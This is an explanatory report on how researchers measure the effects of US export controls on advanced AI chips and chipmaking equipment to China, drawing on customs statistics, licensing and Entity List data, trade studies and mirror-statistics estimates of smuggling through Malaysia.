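# Measuring the effects of AI export controls with trade, entity and market data

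## What the controls restrict and what counts as an effect

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a government licence before sending advanced AI chips, or the equipment used to make them, to China. AI chips are processors built for the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls.

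Whether the controls work is hard to observe directly, because China publishes no inventory of its AI chips and US licensing records are normally confidential. Researchers rely instead on customs statistics, estimates of smuggled chips, lists of restricted companies, company accounts and share prices. These sources often measure something other than what the controls are meant to change.

### Items, organisations and uses

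The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can apply an export control to a product, a named organisation or a use. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule of 7 October 2022 did all three by covering advanced chips and chipmaking items, restricting supplies for supercomputers and semiconductor production, and changing the agency's list of restricted organisations.

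An item control applies to a product regardless of who buys it. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800.

Entity controls apply to named buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send items under US jurisdiction without a licence. Its weakness is that people can form new companies that are not on the list. Chris McGuire (2025), a former National Security Council official, argued in testimony on chipmaking equipment that listing firms one by one cannot keep pace with China's building programme and complex corporate structures, and that only country-wide restrictions would.

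End-use controls depend on what the buyer does with the goods, and usually on what the exporter knows about that use. A component that needs no licence for one factory may need one for a factory that makes advanced chips, even though the customs record looks the same.

Exporters can still ship goods that require a licence if their application is approved. BIS and other agencies review each application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. A change in that policy can allow or block a trade even if the list of controlled goods doesn't change.

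The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, and almost every advanced chip factory uses some. BIS applied a version of the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in 2020, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips, although those chips never entered the United States.

### From Huawei to overseas data centres

The first Trump administration relied mostly on the Entity List, to which BIS added Huawei in May 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes this as an actor-based approach. The October 2022 rule applied to China as a whole. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips that fell just under the new limits, and in October 2023 BIS revised the limits to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was even slower.

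In December 2024 BIS expanded its export controls again. The new rule covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment, and it brought more foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports that BIS announced 140 additions to the Entity List on the same day. This shared timing makes it hard to separate the effect of the listings from the effect of the rule.

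In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well, but it reversed course in July and said it would grant those licences. By then, Chinese authorities were also hindering sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged domestic firms from buying it.

In September 2025 BIS extended its end-user controls to any company at least half owned by listed parties. The Wire China (2025) put the number of companies affected at more than 20,000. Within weeks BIS suspended the measure until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a later notice that extends the suspension.

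In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best chip, in return for a payment to the US government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must show that American customers face no delay, and an independent US laboratory must test each shipment. Sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume of that product sold for use in the United States. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year because firms are more likely to apply when they have a chance of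 approval.

The latest large change concerns remote access, in which a customer uses chips in a data centre abroad over a network and no chip enters the customer's country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 largely ends that. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies across linked data centres, and operators who already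 serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The threshold equals about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, close to TechCrunch's figure of 750, which is reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, the movement of controlled goods to unauthorised users or countries. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which exports now need licences, up from about 40, in addition to a worldwide requirement for firms headquartered in China. The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a global licensing scheme that BIS had never enforced. BIS dated its press release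 Sunday 15 November and the rule took effect on 19 November, so the date of "the announcement" is ambiguous for studies that match it to share prices.

On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other firms in Southeast Asia on the Entity List, citing a risk of diversion. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports a dispute over how far the listing reaches. McGuire noted that it omits the usual footnote on foreign-made goods, but BIS maintains that shipping Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. Congress was meanwhile preparing to attach export-control bills to its year-end defence legislation.

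### What officials say the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 rules as limits on China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those "critical for military advantage". Judging the rules against that aim requires knowing what the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers can obtain. National totals are a poor measure of this, because a military programme might need only a small share of the country's chips.

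The December 2024 package had a broader purpose, which Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarises as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The first goal can be measured by how long Chinese models take to match American ones, and the second by the output of Chinese chip factories. The goals can conflict, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia becomes a customer for Huawei.

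By January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security was writing about technological superiority, American leadership in AI, and conditions meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This aim is relative, so the policy could succeed even if China's computing power doubled, provided America's grew faster.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security focused mainly on circumvention. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop Chinese users from using foreign data centres to access technology they may not import, and also commits the United States to promoting its technology worldwide.

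Some people outside government have a further aim, which is to keep China dependent on American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) contrasts this camp, which includes Nvidia's Jensen Huang and thinks tighter controls only speed up China's self-reliance, with those who want to use America's lead in computing power while it lasts. Huang's camp could count a rise in Nvidia's sales to China as a success and the other camp could count it as a failure, so the revenue figure cannot settle which is right.

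### Four things an indicator may measure

There are four things to measure about the controls: how much the rules restrict, which exports stop, how much computing power China ends up with, and how that changes AI or military capability. Much confusion about the controls comes from treating a measure of one as a measure of another.

Legal restriction is the easiest to measure. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the performance of controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips and calculates that relaxing the rules would shrink the gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That figure changes with the rules, whether or not any chips are shipped. Counts of listed entities also change with the rules. The ownership rule of September 2025 added thousands of companies on paper, and its suspension removed them.

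Licence approvals do not measure how many chips reach China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved licences for nearly 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* notes that it remains unclear how many of them reached China. A buyer may let a licence lapse, or Beijing may pressure the buyer not to use it. Approvals also omit smuggled chips, which enter China without a licence.

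The computing power that Chinese companies can use depends on chips bought earlier, made at home and rented abroad, as well as on those now entering China. The Information reported that, after the November rule, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Chinese import statistics would not show those chips or their loss.

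The step officials care about is the last one, from computing power to capability, and it has the weakest data. Better algorithms can get more capability from the same number of chips, and a company short of chips may cut back the service it sells to customers before it cuts the training of new models. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, warned that the November rule could slow next-generation models in the short term. Lau is well placed to know, but he is an interested party and made this forecast within days of the announcement.

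### Compared with what?

At any of these levels, an effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the controls. Nobody can observe the second part, the counterfactual. A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing would have changed without the controls, which is very unlikely in the chip industry.

Difference-in-differences is the standard repair. It compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group. Take some invented figures for China's imports of two kinds of chip, only one of which a new rule covers:

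| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled chips | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Uncontrolled chips | 100 | 130 | +30 |

If imports of controlled chips fall from 100 to 80 after a rule takes effect, while imports of uncontrolled chips grow by 30, the estimated effect of the rule is 80 − 130, or −50. This estimate assumes that imports of controlled chips would also have grown by 30 without the rule, reaching 130. Looking only at controlled chips would give an effect of −20.

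This method works only if both groups were on parallel paths and the rule did not affect the comparison group. If 10 of the 30 units of growth came from buyers who took uncontrolled chips because they could no longer get controlled ones, the comparison group would have grown by only 20 without the rule. The controlled chips would then have reached 120, and the true effect is −40. The comparison counts the substitution twice, once as lost sales of controlled chips and again as growth in uncontrolled ones. This is a serious worry with AI chips because Nvidia repeatedly designed products for those displaced buyers.

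The same figures can change for reasons other than the controls, such as the chip industry's cycle of shortage and glut. Worldwide chip sales were already falling when BIS issued the October 2022 rule, and the AI boom that followed raised demand for Nvidia's processors almost everywhere. A fall in Chinese purchases in early 2023 may therefore be partly due to the slump, and a later rise does not necessarily mean that restricted chips were getting past the controls.

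Tariffs also affect prices and trade routes, and they have changed at much the same times as the controls. The US Trade Representative found in December 2025 that China's semiconductor policies were open to trade action, according to Legis1. Later meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping produced a $30 billion framework for tariff cuts and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

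Chinese industrial policy is harder to separate from the controls' effects, because it is partly an independent cause of growth in Chinese chipmaking and partly a response to the controls. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, five years before Huawei's listing, and Legis1, summarising a Congressional Research Service report on older types of chip, puts state funding above $150 billion. Some of the growth would have happened without the controls, but some happened because they gave officials a reason to spend more and customers a reason to buy Chinese. A study that subtracts all of this growth as background will miss one of the controls' main consequences, but if it subtracts none, it will attribute the results of a decade of subsidy to the controls.

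Stockpiling can also make a rule's effect look larger than it is. Buyers who expect new controls order early, and BIS sometimes gives them time to do so. The December 2024 controls took effect on 2 December, but exporters had until 31 December to comply for certain items. In the invented example, if 15 of the 100 controlled chips bought before the rule were stockpiled, the normal level was 85 and the estimated effect shrinks from −50 to −35. Even −35 overstates the effect, because Chinese buyers met some of their later demand from the stockpile.

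## Customs statistics on chips and chipmaking equipment

Customs offices publish monthly figures on imports and exports, by product and partner country. These figures are the most regular public record of the chip trade, and much of the economic research on the controls uses them. But customs officers classify goods mainly to charge duties, so their categories leave out the features that determine whether an export needs a licence, such as how many operations a chip performs per second.

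### Where chips and machines appear

Nearly all countries classify goods with the Harmonized System and use the same first six digits in their product numbers (HS codes). Integrated circuits fall under heading 8542, which is divided into processors and controllers (854231), memory (854232), amplifiers (854233) and other circuits (854239). Machines for making chips fall under 848620. Countries can add digits for finer categories. China's tariff uses eight digits, Japan's export statistics use nine, and Korean and US export statistics use ten.

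Customs classifies an AI chip as a processor under 854231 only if it is shipped on its own. Many are shipped inside servers, which fall under heading 8471 with other computers, or on circuit boards that customs may record as computer parts under 847330. *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024) uses 847330 to track graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses 32 codes for chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment, none of which covers servers or computer parts.

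US export figures also exclude Nvidia chips that go straight from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to a buyer or server assembler elsewhere in Asia. A fall in US processor exports to China therefore mostly concerns other processors. The figures exclude some American companies' machines too, because customs data classify machines by where they come from, regardless of who owns the company. Applied Materials and Lam Research, two large American equipment makers, have factories in Singapore and Malaysia, so some of their machines count as Asian exports even though the companies include the sales in their accounts.

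### Why a complete ban can look small

Suppose controlled chips make up 5% of the trade value under a customs code. A complete ban on them lowers the total from 100 to 95, which is easy to miss when monthly totals vary by more than that. If trade in the remaining chips grows by 8% over the same period, the total ends at 95 × 1.08 = 102.6, so the code shows 2.6% growth even though the ban is fully effective.

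An analyst can't learn much about trade in controlled goods from the change in a customs code's total. A 20% fall in trade under the code could mean that controlled goods made up 20% of it and stopped completely, or that they made up 40% and fell by half. To tell which happened, the analyst needs to know the controlled share, which customs statistics do not give.

Licensing figures suggest that controlled goods are often a small share of trade. In 2022, the United States exported $153.8 billion of goods to China, including $1.1 billion, or 0.72%, under a BIS licence, according to *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China* (Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues, 2024). That figure covers all goods, not just chips, and leaves out sales that the rules prevented.

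Deseatnicov and colleagues, in a study published by Hitotsubashi University, tried to solve the problem by matching BIS's Export Control Classification Numbers, which describe controlled goods by their technical features, to ten-digit US export codes. They did this by hand, with a German government list, and with language models that score how close two product descriptions are in meaning. Their six versions of the match place between 22% and 40% of US exports to China in the controlled group. Only 0.72% needed a licence, so even the matched ten-digit codes consist largely of goods that anyone may export freely.

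Deseatnicov and colleagues compared US exports to China with exports to other countries from January 2017 to December 2021. They found no sign that controls had reduced sales of controlled products to China, and in some versions of the analysis those sales rose. Each additional percentage point of Chinese tariffs lowered US exports by about 2.9%.

This result provides little evidence about AI chips because the data end ten months before the October 2022 rule. It is also weak evidence about the earlier controls. The list of controlled products barely changed during those five years, so the main estimate mostly shows whether listed products sold better or worse in China than elsewhere. If Chinese companies already had especially strong demand for advanced goods, that demand would hide a loss of sales. The researchers also offer the simpler explanation that exporters replaced controlled items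 with uncontrolled ones under the same customs code.

The matching method narrows Korean data even less. In *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, Kim and Cho (2024) found that about 92% of Korea's chip exports to China and Hong Kong were linked to at least one US control number, so the method excluded only about 8%. They found no Korean customs codes for 3A090 and 4A090, the BIS control numbers for advanced AI chips and computers that contain them, so they used related controls instead.

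### Value, quantity and unit price

Customs offices usually record a shipment's value and quantity. Dividing value by quantity gives a unit price, but this is an average over everything in the customs code, so it can change when no seller has changed a price. For example, a country might import 90 chips at $10 and ten at $1,000, for a total of $10,900. If a ban stops the ten expensive chips and buyers replace them with ten more cheap ones, the country still imports 100 chips, but their total value falls by 91%, to $1,000. The unit price also falls by 91%, from $109 to $10.

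In December 2020, BIS put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List. Hayakawa estimates that the quantity of chipmaking machines going from the United States to China rose by 88% afterward and their unit price fell by 44%. Their total value stayed about the same, so value data alone would not have shown the change. Chinese buyers most likely switched to cheaper machines for older kinds of chips, perhaps because they expected more restrictions.

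Kim and Cho used monthly data from January 2018 to March 2024 and found that Korean memory chip exports to China and Hong Kong fell by 32% after October 2022, relative to Korean exports to other places. The unit price fell by 35%, and the quantity did not change significantly. Total Korean chip exports to China fell by 14%. Kim and Cho conclude that Korean companies moved from advanced memory to cheaper products to stay within the US rules.

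That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The October 2022 rule mainly restricted AI processors and the machines for making advanced chips, and BIS did not control high-bandwidth memory until December 2024. A change in Korea's other markets could produce the same pattern. Korean companies make high-bandwidth memory for Nvidia's processors, which TSMC assembles in Taiwan, and sales of this memory grew quickly in the AI boom. Because it is expensive, those sales would raise the average price of Korean memory exports outside China and make the price of exports to China look low in comparison.

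Hayakawa finds a similar fall in Korean memory exports after October 2022, of 31%, also through lower prices. But Hayakawa also estimates a 39% fall after the foreign direct product rule was tightened against Huawei in August 2020, while Kim and Cho find no significant drop in export value at that date. The disagreement is puzzling because Samsung and SK Hynix, Korea's two large memory makers, stopped supplying Huawei at about that time.

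### Why researchers add Hong Kong to China

Much of what Hong Kong imports goes on to the mainland. Hayakawa reports that in recent years over 90% of the American goods that Hong Kong re-exported went to mainland China, while 2–3% went to Taiwan, the second-largest destination. Counting only direct shipments to the mainland would miss this trade and could make a change of route look like a change in supply. Including Hong Kong also matches US export control rules, which have treated exports to Hong Kong as exports to China since December 2020.

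Hayakawa, Kim and Cho, and Bonnet and colleagues all combine trade with mainland China and Hong Kong, and Bonnet and colleagues add Macao. They also use exporters' records, partly to avoid counting goods twice when they enter Hong Kong and then the mainland. Chinese import statistics normally cover the mainland alone, so they differ from these combined export figures even when both are accurate. Researchers who look for smuggling compare exporters' and importers' records, known as mirror statistics, and first have to allow for ordinary differences like this one.

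### US and Taiwanese chip exports after the 2022 rules

Bonnet and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, have the longest series that covers the main controls. They use monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, though some of the Asian series stop a few months earlier. They examine four rounds of controls that applied to all of China, dated June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023, and leave out Entity List additions because these affect single companies. (Their description of the last round includes memory controls and 140 listings that BIS actually adopted in December 2024, after their data end.)

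Their method adds another comparison to an ordinary difference-in-differences. They take the change in exports of controlled products to China and compare it both with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China. In simplified form, the equation is

exports = exp(β × after × China × controlled + fixed effects)

Each of the three words equals 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise, so β applies only to controlled products going to China after a rule. The fixed effects absorb anything that changes a country's trade in all these products in a given month, such as a recession, and anything that changes one product's sales everywhere, such as a worldwide shortage. The percentage effect is e^β − 1. For US chips, β is −0.243, which gives a fall of 21.6%.

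That estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and a version that uses logarithms gives a larger fall of 36%. There are also reasons to doubt that the estimate measures the loss of AI chips. Bonnet and colleagues count 11 of their 13 chip codes as controlled from October 2022, but only four of the 13 cover complete integrated circuits, so at least seven of the 11 must cover other things, such as diodes, transistors, switches or parts. US chip exports to China had also been falling since the second half of 2021, before BIS issued any of the 2022 rules.

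Bonnet and colleagues also calculate the export tax that would have reduced trade by the same amount. They assume that exports fall by 5% for every 1% of tax, so a 21.6% fall corresponds to a tax of 21.6 ÷ 5, or about 4.3%. This figure is useful for comparing the controls with tariffs, but it doesn't reflect how the controls work. A tax makes every chip slightly more expensive, whereas the controls stopped exports of some chips altogether and left most unaffected. The average therefore looks mild, as it did with the 5% ban.

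Using data on 36 exporting countries and 672 machinery and electronics products from January 2018 to September 2023, Hayakawa estimates that the value of US processor exports to China fell by 64% after October 2022. This was mostly because the quantity fell by 56%, while the unit price did not change significantly. Processor exports had been slipping since mid-2021, so some of the decline came before October 2022. Hayakawa finds no fall after BIS listed Huawei in 2019, possibly because other phone makers bought the chips that Huawei could not.

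Taiwan's trade is more closely tied to Nvidia's business. Hayakawa finds that Taiwanese exports to China under 847330, the code for computer parts, grew by 26% in value and 40% in quantity after the US government restricted Nvidia's best chips in August 2022. Hayakawa attributes this growth to sales of Nvidia's slower A800 and H800 chips, which is plausible, although the code also covers ordinary parts for personal computers. If Hayakawa is right, restricting the best chips increased total trade under the code that includes them.

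Estimates for Taiwan's exports under the chip codes themselves conflict. Hayakawa finds no significant change in "other circuits", Taiwan's main chip export, after either the 2020 or the 2022 rules. Bonnet and colleagues, using a broader group of codes and nearly a year more data, find that Taiwanese chip exports to China fell by 26%. Taiwan was the only exporter outside the United States for which they found a clear fall, and they link this to TSMC's close ties with American chip designers.

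### Equipment exports from Europe and Japan

After the US rules, exports of controlled types of chipmaking equipment to China from the six exporters other than the United States rose by 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year, according to Bonnet and colleagues. The European Union's exports rose by 139%, Singapore's by 94% and Japan's by 65%, while Taiwan's fell by 38%. US equipment exports did not change significantly. Bonnet and colleagues therefore argue that controls by one country can enlarge the market for its competitors.

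Hayakawa's figures seem to contradict this on nearly every point:

| Study | Data | US equipment exports to China | Other equipment exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayakawa | January 2018 to September 2023 | −63% after October 2022 | Netherlands −61%, after allowing for a rush of orders; Japan no significant change |
| Bonnet and colleagues | January 2017 to August 2024 | No significant change | EU +139%; Japan +65% |

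Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. Consider some invented figures for a year in which China starts building many more chip factories:

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| US machines sold to China | 100 | 100 |
| Other countries' machines sold to China | 100 | 200 |
| US machines sold elsewhere | 100 | 100 |

Bonnet and colleagues compare US sales to China with US sales elsewhere. That comparison would show no effect here, because both stayed at 100. Hayakawa's method includes a comparison of US sales to China with other countries' sales to China, which would show an effect of −50%, because American companies did half as well as their competitors. The −63% therefore partly measures lost market share and is compatible with flat dollar sales.

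Hayakawa's estimate can exaggerate the effect on American companies if their lost customers went to competitors in the comparison group, as Hayakawa acknowledges. Estimating Dutch and Japanese exports separately hardly changed the figure, but other suppliers remained in the comparison group. Bonnet and colleagues' main equation cannot separate the effect of a US rule from a rise in Chinese demand for the same machines. When they allow for changes in Chinese demand for broader product groups, defined by four-digit codes, the estimated increase falls from 66% to about 37%. China's investment boom may therefore account for a large part of the 66%.

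Japan announced its own equipment controls on 31 March 2023 and applied them from 23 July. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September, after Hayakawa's Dutch data end in August. Hayakawa finds no significant change in Dutch exports after October 2022 without a separate term for the months from April 2023, when Chinese companies were hurrying to buy before the new rules. The 61% fall appears only when that term is included. Dutch exports in those months were nearly four times as high as they would otherwise have been.

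Combining the two Dutch estimates reduces the conflict. A 61% fall followed by a nearly fourfold rise leaves exports about 50% higher in the summer of 2023 than before October 2022. Bonnet and colleagues have no separate term for the Dutch and Japanese rules, so their increase for the EU includes the summer 2023 rush and another year of strong sales. Leaving out that term is reasonable for measuring what happened after Washington began its campaign, since Washington was pressing both governments to join. However, the increase does not show that Dutch machines replaced American ones.

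The estimate for American equipment is also less certain than either paper suggests on its own. In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi included the US rule as a control variable in an analysis of Chinese import records from January 2021 to December 2023. Their main estimate is a 27% fall in China's purchases of American machines, which is not statistically significant. When they allow each country's sales of each product to follow their own trend, the estimate becomes a 43% increase. These results suggest that American suppliers lost market share in China, but the trade data do not establish how much they lost in sales.

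### Replacement, early buying or older factories

There are three popular explanations for the surge in equipment imports, with different implications for policy. Chinese companies may have replaced American machines with European and Japanese ones. They may have bought early, in anticipation of further controls. Or they may have been equipping factories for older types of chip, which the controls mostly do not restrict.

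Other countries' gains in equipment sales to China do not roughly match America's losses, so replacement of American suppliers cannot fully explain the trade figures. According to Bonnet and colleagues, China's total equipment imports nearly doubled in December 2023 compared with a year earlier, and US exports dipped only slightly after October 2022 before recovering somewhat. Some replacement probably took place within that growth, because American companies would normally have expected a larger share of it. Chinese customers also seem to have replaced the best machines with less advanced ones. Bonnet and colleagues cite reports that companies unable to buy the most advanced equipment from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, bought more of the models still on sale.

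The timing fits early buying well. Besides the surge in Dutch sales, Hayakawa finds that Japanese equipment exports to China were about 80% higher than expected from April 2023 until Japan's controls began. The increases in both countries came from higher unit prices, not significantly larger quantities, which suggests that Chinese companies were buying more expensive machines or paying more to secure them. Dutch sales of one type of lithography equipment were about six times as high as expected in the months after the Dutch rule took effect. Hayakawa and colleagues attribute this to ASML's permission to keep shipping certain machines until the end of 2023. China's equipment imports eased during 2024.

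Japan's figures are harder to explain by companies buying early to beat the July deadline, because exports should then have fallen after it. Hayakawa and colleagues estimate that Japanese equipment exports to China were 21% higher than expected between the announcement and the deadline, and 75% higher from August to December 2023. Slow deliveries may explain part of the later increase, since a factory can order a machine months before it ships. Buyers may also have feared another round of controls. The comparison group, 42 countries to which Japanese companies can export under a general licence, also raised the estimates. Sales to that group fell after March 2023, mainly because Taiwan bought less, which makes Chinese demand look stronger than it was.

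China's import records help with the third explanation, because they divide 848620 into ten types of machine. Hayakawa and colleagues used these to see which Japanese products gained after Japan's rule took effect:

| Type of machine from Japan | Change in China's imports after the rule |
|---|---|
| Step-and-repeat aligners, a type of lithography machine | About five times as high |
| Other machines | +73% |
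| Chemical vapour deposition | No significant change |
| Physical vapour deposition | −65% |

The rise in aligner imports seems to come from demand at older factories. Japan's rule covers only the more advanced kind of lithography machine that Japanese companies make, and Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that Chinese buyers bought simpler models to produce power chips, which electric vehicles use. The fall in imports of equipment for physical vapour deposition, which coats silicon with thin films, could be an effect of the controls, as Japan restricted 11 kinds of deposition equipment. But those imports had already dropped by 46% between the announcement and the deadline, when early buying should have raised them. Imports of equipment for chemical vapour deposition, a similar process, barely changed. Because these machines are expensive and arrive a few at a time, five months of data may be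 too little to separate an effect from ordinary variation.

Wider evidence also points to growth in factories that make older types of chips. Bonnet and colleagues show China's share of world output rising sharply during 2023, as new plants opened after years of subsidy. Those plants must have ordered many of their machines before October 2022. Customs records cannot show where a machine ended up, and the same lithography model can equip a factory for car chips or, with more processing steps, help to make fairly advanced processors.

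Early buying best explains the peak in 2023, and investment in older factories best explains why underlying demand was so strong. The replacement of American suppliers partly explains which companies made the sales, but it explains much less of the total. A longer series would test this, because companies that bought machines years ahead should buy fewer later, while companies with growing factories should keep buying. The equipment series of Bonnet and colleagues ends in 2024, which is too early to tell.

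A company that buys a chipmaking machine just before a ban gets equipment that it could not have bought afterwards and can use for many years, whereas stockpiling a product that stays on sale only moves a purchase forward. The months between the announcement of a rule and its enforcement may therefore have given Chinese chipmakers a lasting increase in capacity.

### China's chip imports in 2025 and 2026

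China's chip imports have grown very quickly in the latest figures, but most of the increase is in price. Lenta.ru's *Партнер России нарастил импорт чипов на 52 процента* (2026) gives Chinese customs data for January to May 2026, from which the table derives the figures for 2025:

| | January–May 2025 | January–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $156.7 billion | $238.4 billion | +52.1% |
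| Number of chips | 231 billion | 251 billion | +8.5% |
| Value per chip | $0.68 | $0.95 | +40% |

The chips in these totals cost an average of 95 cents each, and AI processors barely affect the figures. If China imported 100,000 AI processors at an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would add about 1% to the value of chip imports for those five months and less than 0.0001% to the number of chips.

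Growth had been slower in 2025. Zheng (2025) reports in *Consumer goods trade fuels Guangdong's growth from January to October* that Guangdong, the southern province where much of China's electronics industry is located, imported chips worth 1.05 trillion yuan in the first ten months of that year, up 14.6%. Its imports of computers and their parts, the category that includes AI servers, rose 21.2% to more than 287 billion yuan. One province is an imperfect guide to the country, but Guangdong's chip imports alone were worth about $148 billion.

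The increase continued through the summer of 2026. China's customs spokesman said that chip imports in the first nine months were 56.6% higher than a year earlier, and imports of storage units such as solid-state drives were 150% higher (黃, 2026, *【數據解讀】海關：首三季中國進口存儲部件增1.5倍，集成電路增57%*). These rates appear to be in yuan, which has strengthened, so growth in dollars would be higher. The spokesman's summary included no figure for chipmaking equipment, which the detailed customs tables list under code 848620.

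Memory accounts for much of the price rise. In Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026), the Chinese memory maker CXMT says prices have risen sharply since the second half of 2025 and attributes this to AI demand and tight supply. The effect is strong in Korea's export figures. According to Global Times' *South Korea's ICT exports to Chinese mainland, HK jump 213.1% in Oct* (2026), Korea's exports of information and communications technology to mainland China and Hong Kong reached $27.21 billion in October 2026, more than three times the level of a year earlier. Korea's exports of these goods to the whole world also more than tripled, so the rise was not specific to China. A fall like the 32% that Kim and Cho measured after October 2022 would be hard to detect in a series that now moves this much.

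China's other imports have also become more expensive. Коммерсантъ's *Китайский импорт вышел на новый рекорд* (2026) reports that total imports in October 2026 were 41.6% higher in dollars than a year earlier, and attributes the rise more to prices than to stronger demand. China paid 41% more for imported oil that month, although the volume fell by 13%. The stronger yuan also increased the dollar totals.

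China's chip exports have grown faster than its imports. Bonnet and colleagues had earlier found that exports of controlled types of chip fell by about 18% after the US rules, and concluded that Chinese customers were absorbing the extra production. But in the first ten months of 2025, China's chip exports rose by 24.7% to 1.16 trillion yuan, according to *China’s foreign trade in goods grew 3.6% in the first 10 months*. They roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times, and in October they reached $39.6 billion, 137% more than a year earlier, according to Коммерсантъ. Higher memory prices also inflate these figures, but Chinese factories are clearly no longer producing only for the home market.

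China's chip imports have grown more slowly than worldwide chip sales, but export controls are only one possible cause. Worldwide sales in April 2026 were 93.9% higher than a year earlier, according to industry figures in Lenta.ru, while China's imports for January to May grew by 52.1%, a gap of about 42 percentage points. Sales grew fastest in the Americas, at 115.8%, so a boom there could produce a gap even if nothing restricted China's imports. Chinese factories also made 23.3% more chips in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times, and some of these replaced imports. Any AI processors that entered China inside servers count as computers, so the import figure excludes them.

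## Estimates of chips diverted to China

Chips that reach China without a licence barely affect national import totals, so researchers estimate their number indirectly. Some compare two countries' records of the same trade and look for goods that only one recorded. Others collect known smuggling cases and scale up the total to account for undiscovered ones. Their estimates range from a few hundred chips to more than a million.

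### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

Mirror statistics compare two countries' records of the same trade. Each sale should appear as an export in one and an import in the other. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a November 2026 analysis by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap of $3.2 billion.

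Smuggling could plausibly produce this gap. Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese importer has little reason to hide them from customs. The exporter has more reason, especially since July 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That requirement began 18 months into the two-year period, so a gap that widened after July 2025 would fit smuggling better than one that had been there from the start.

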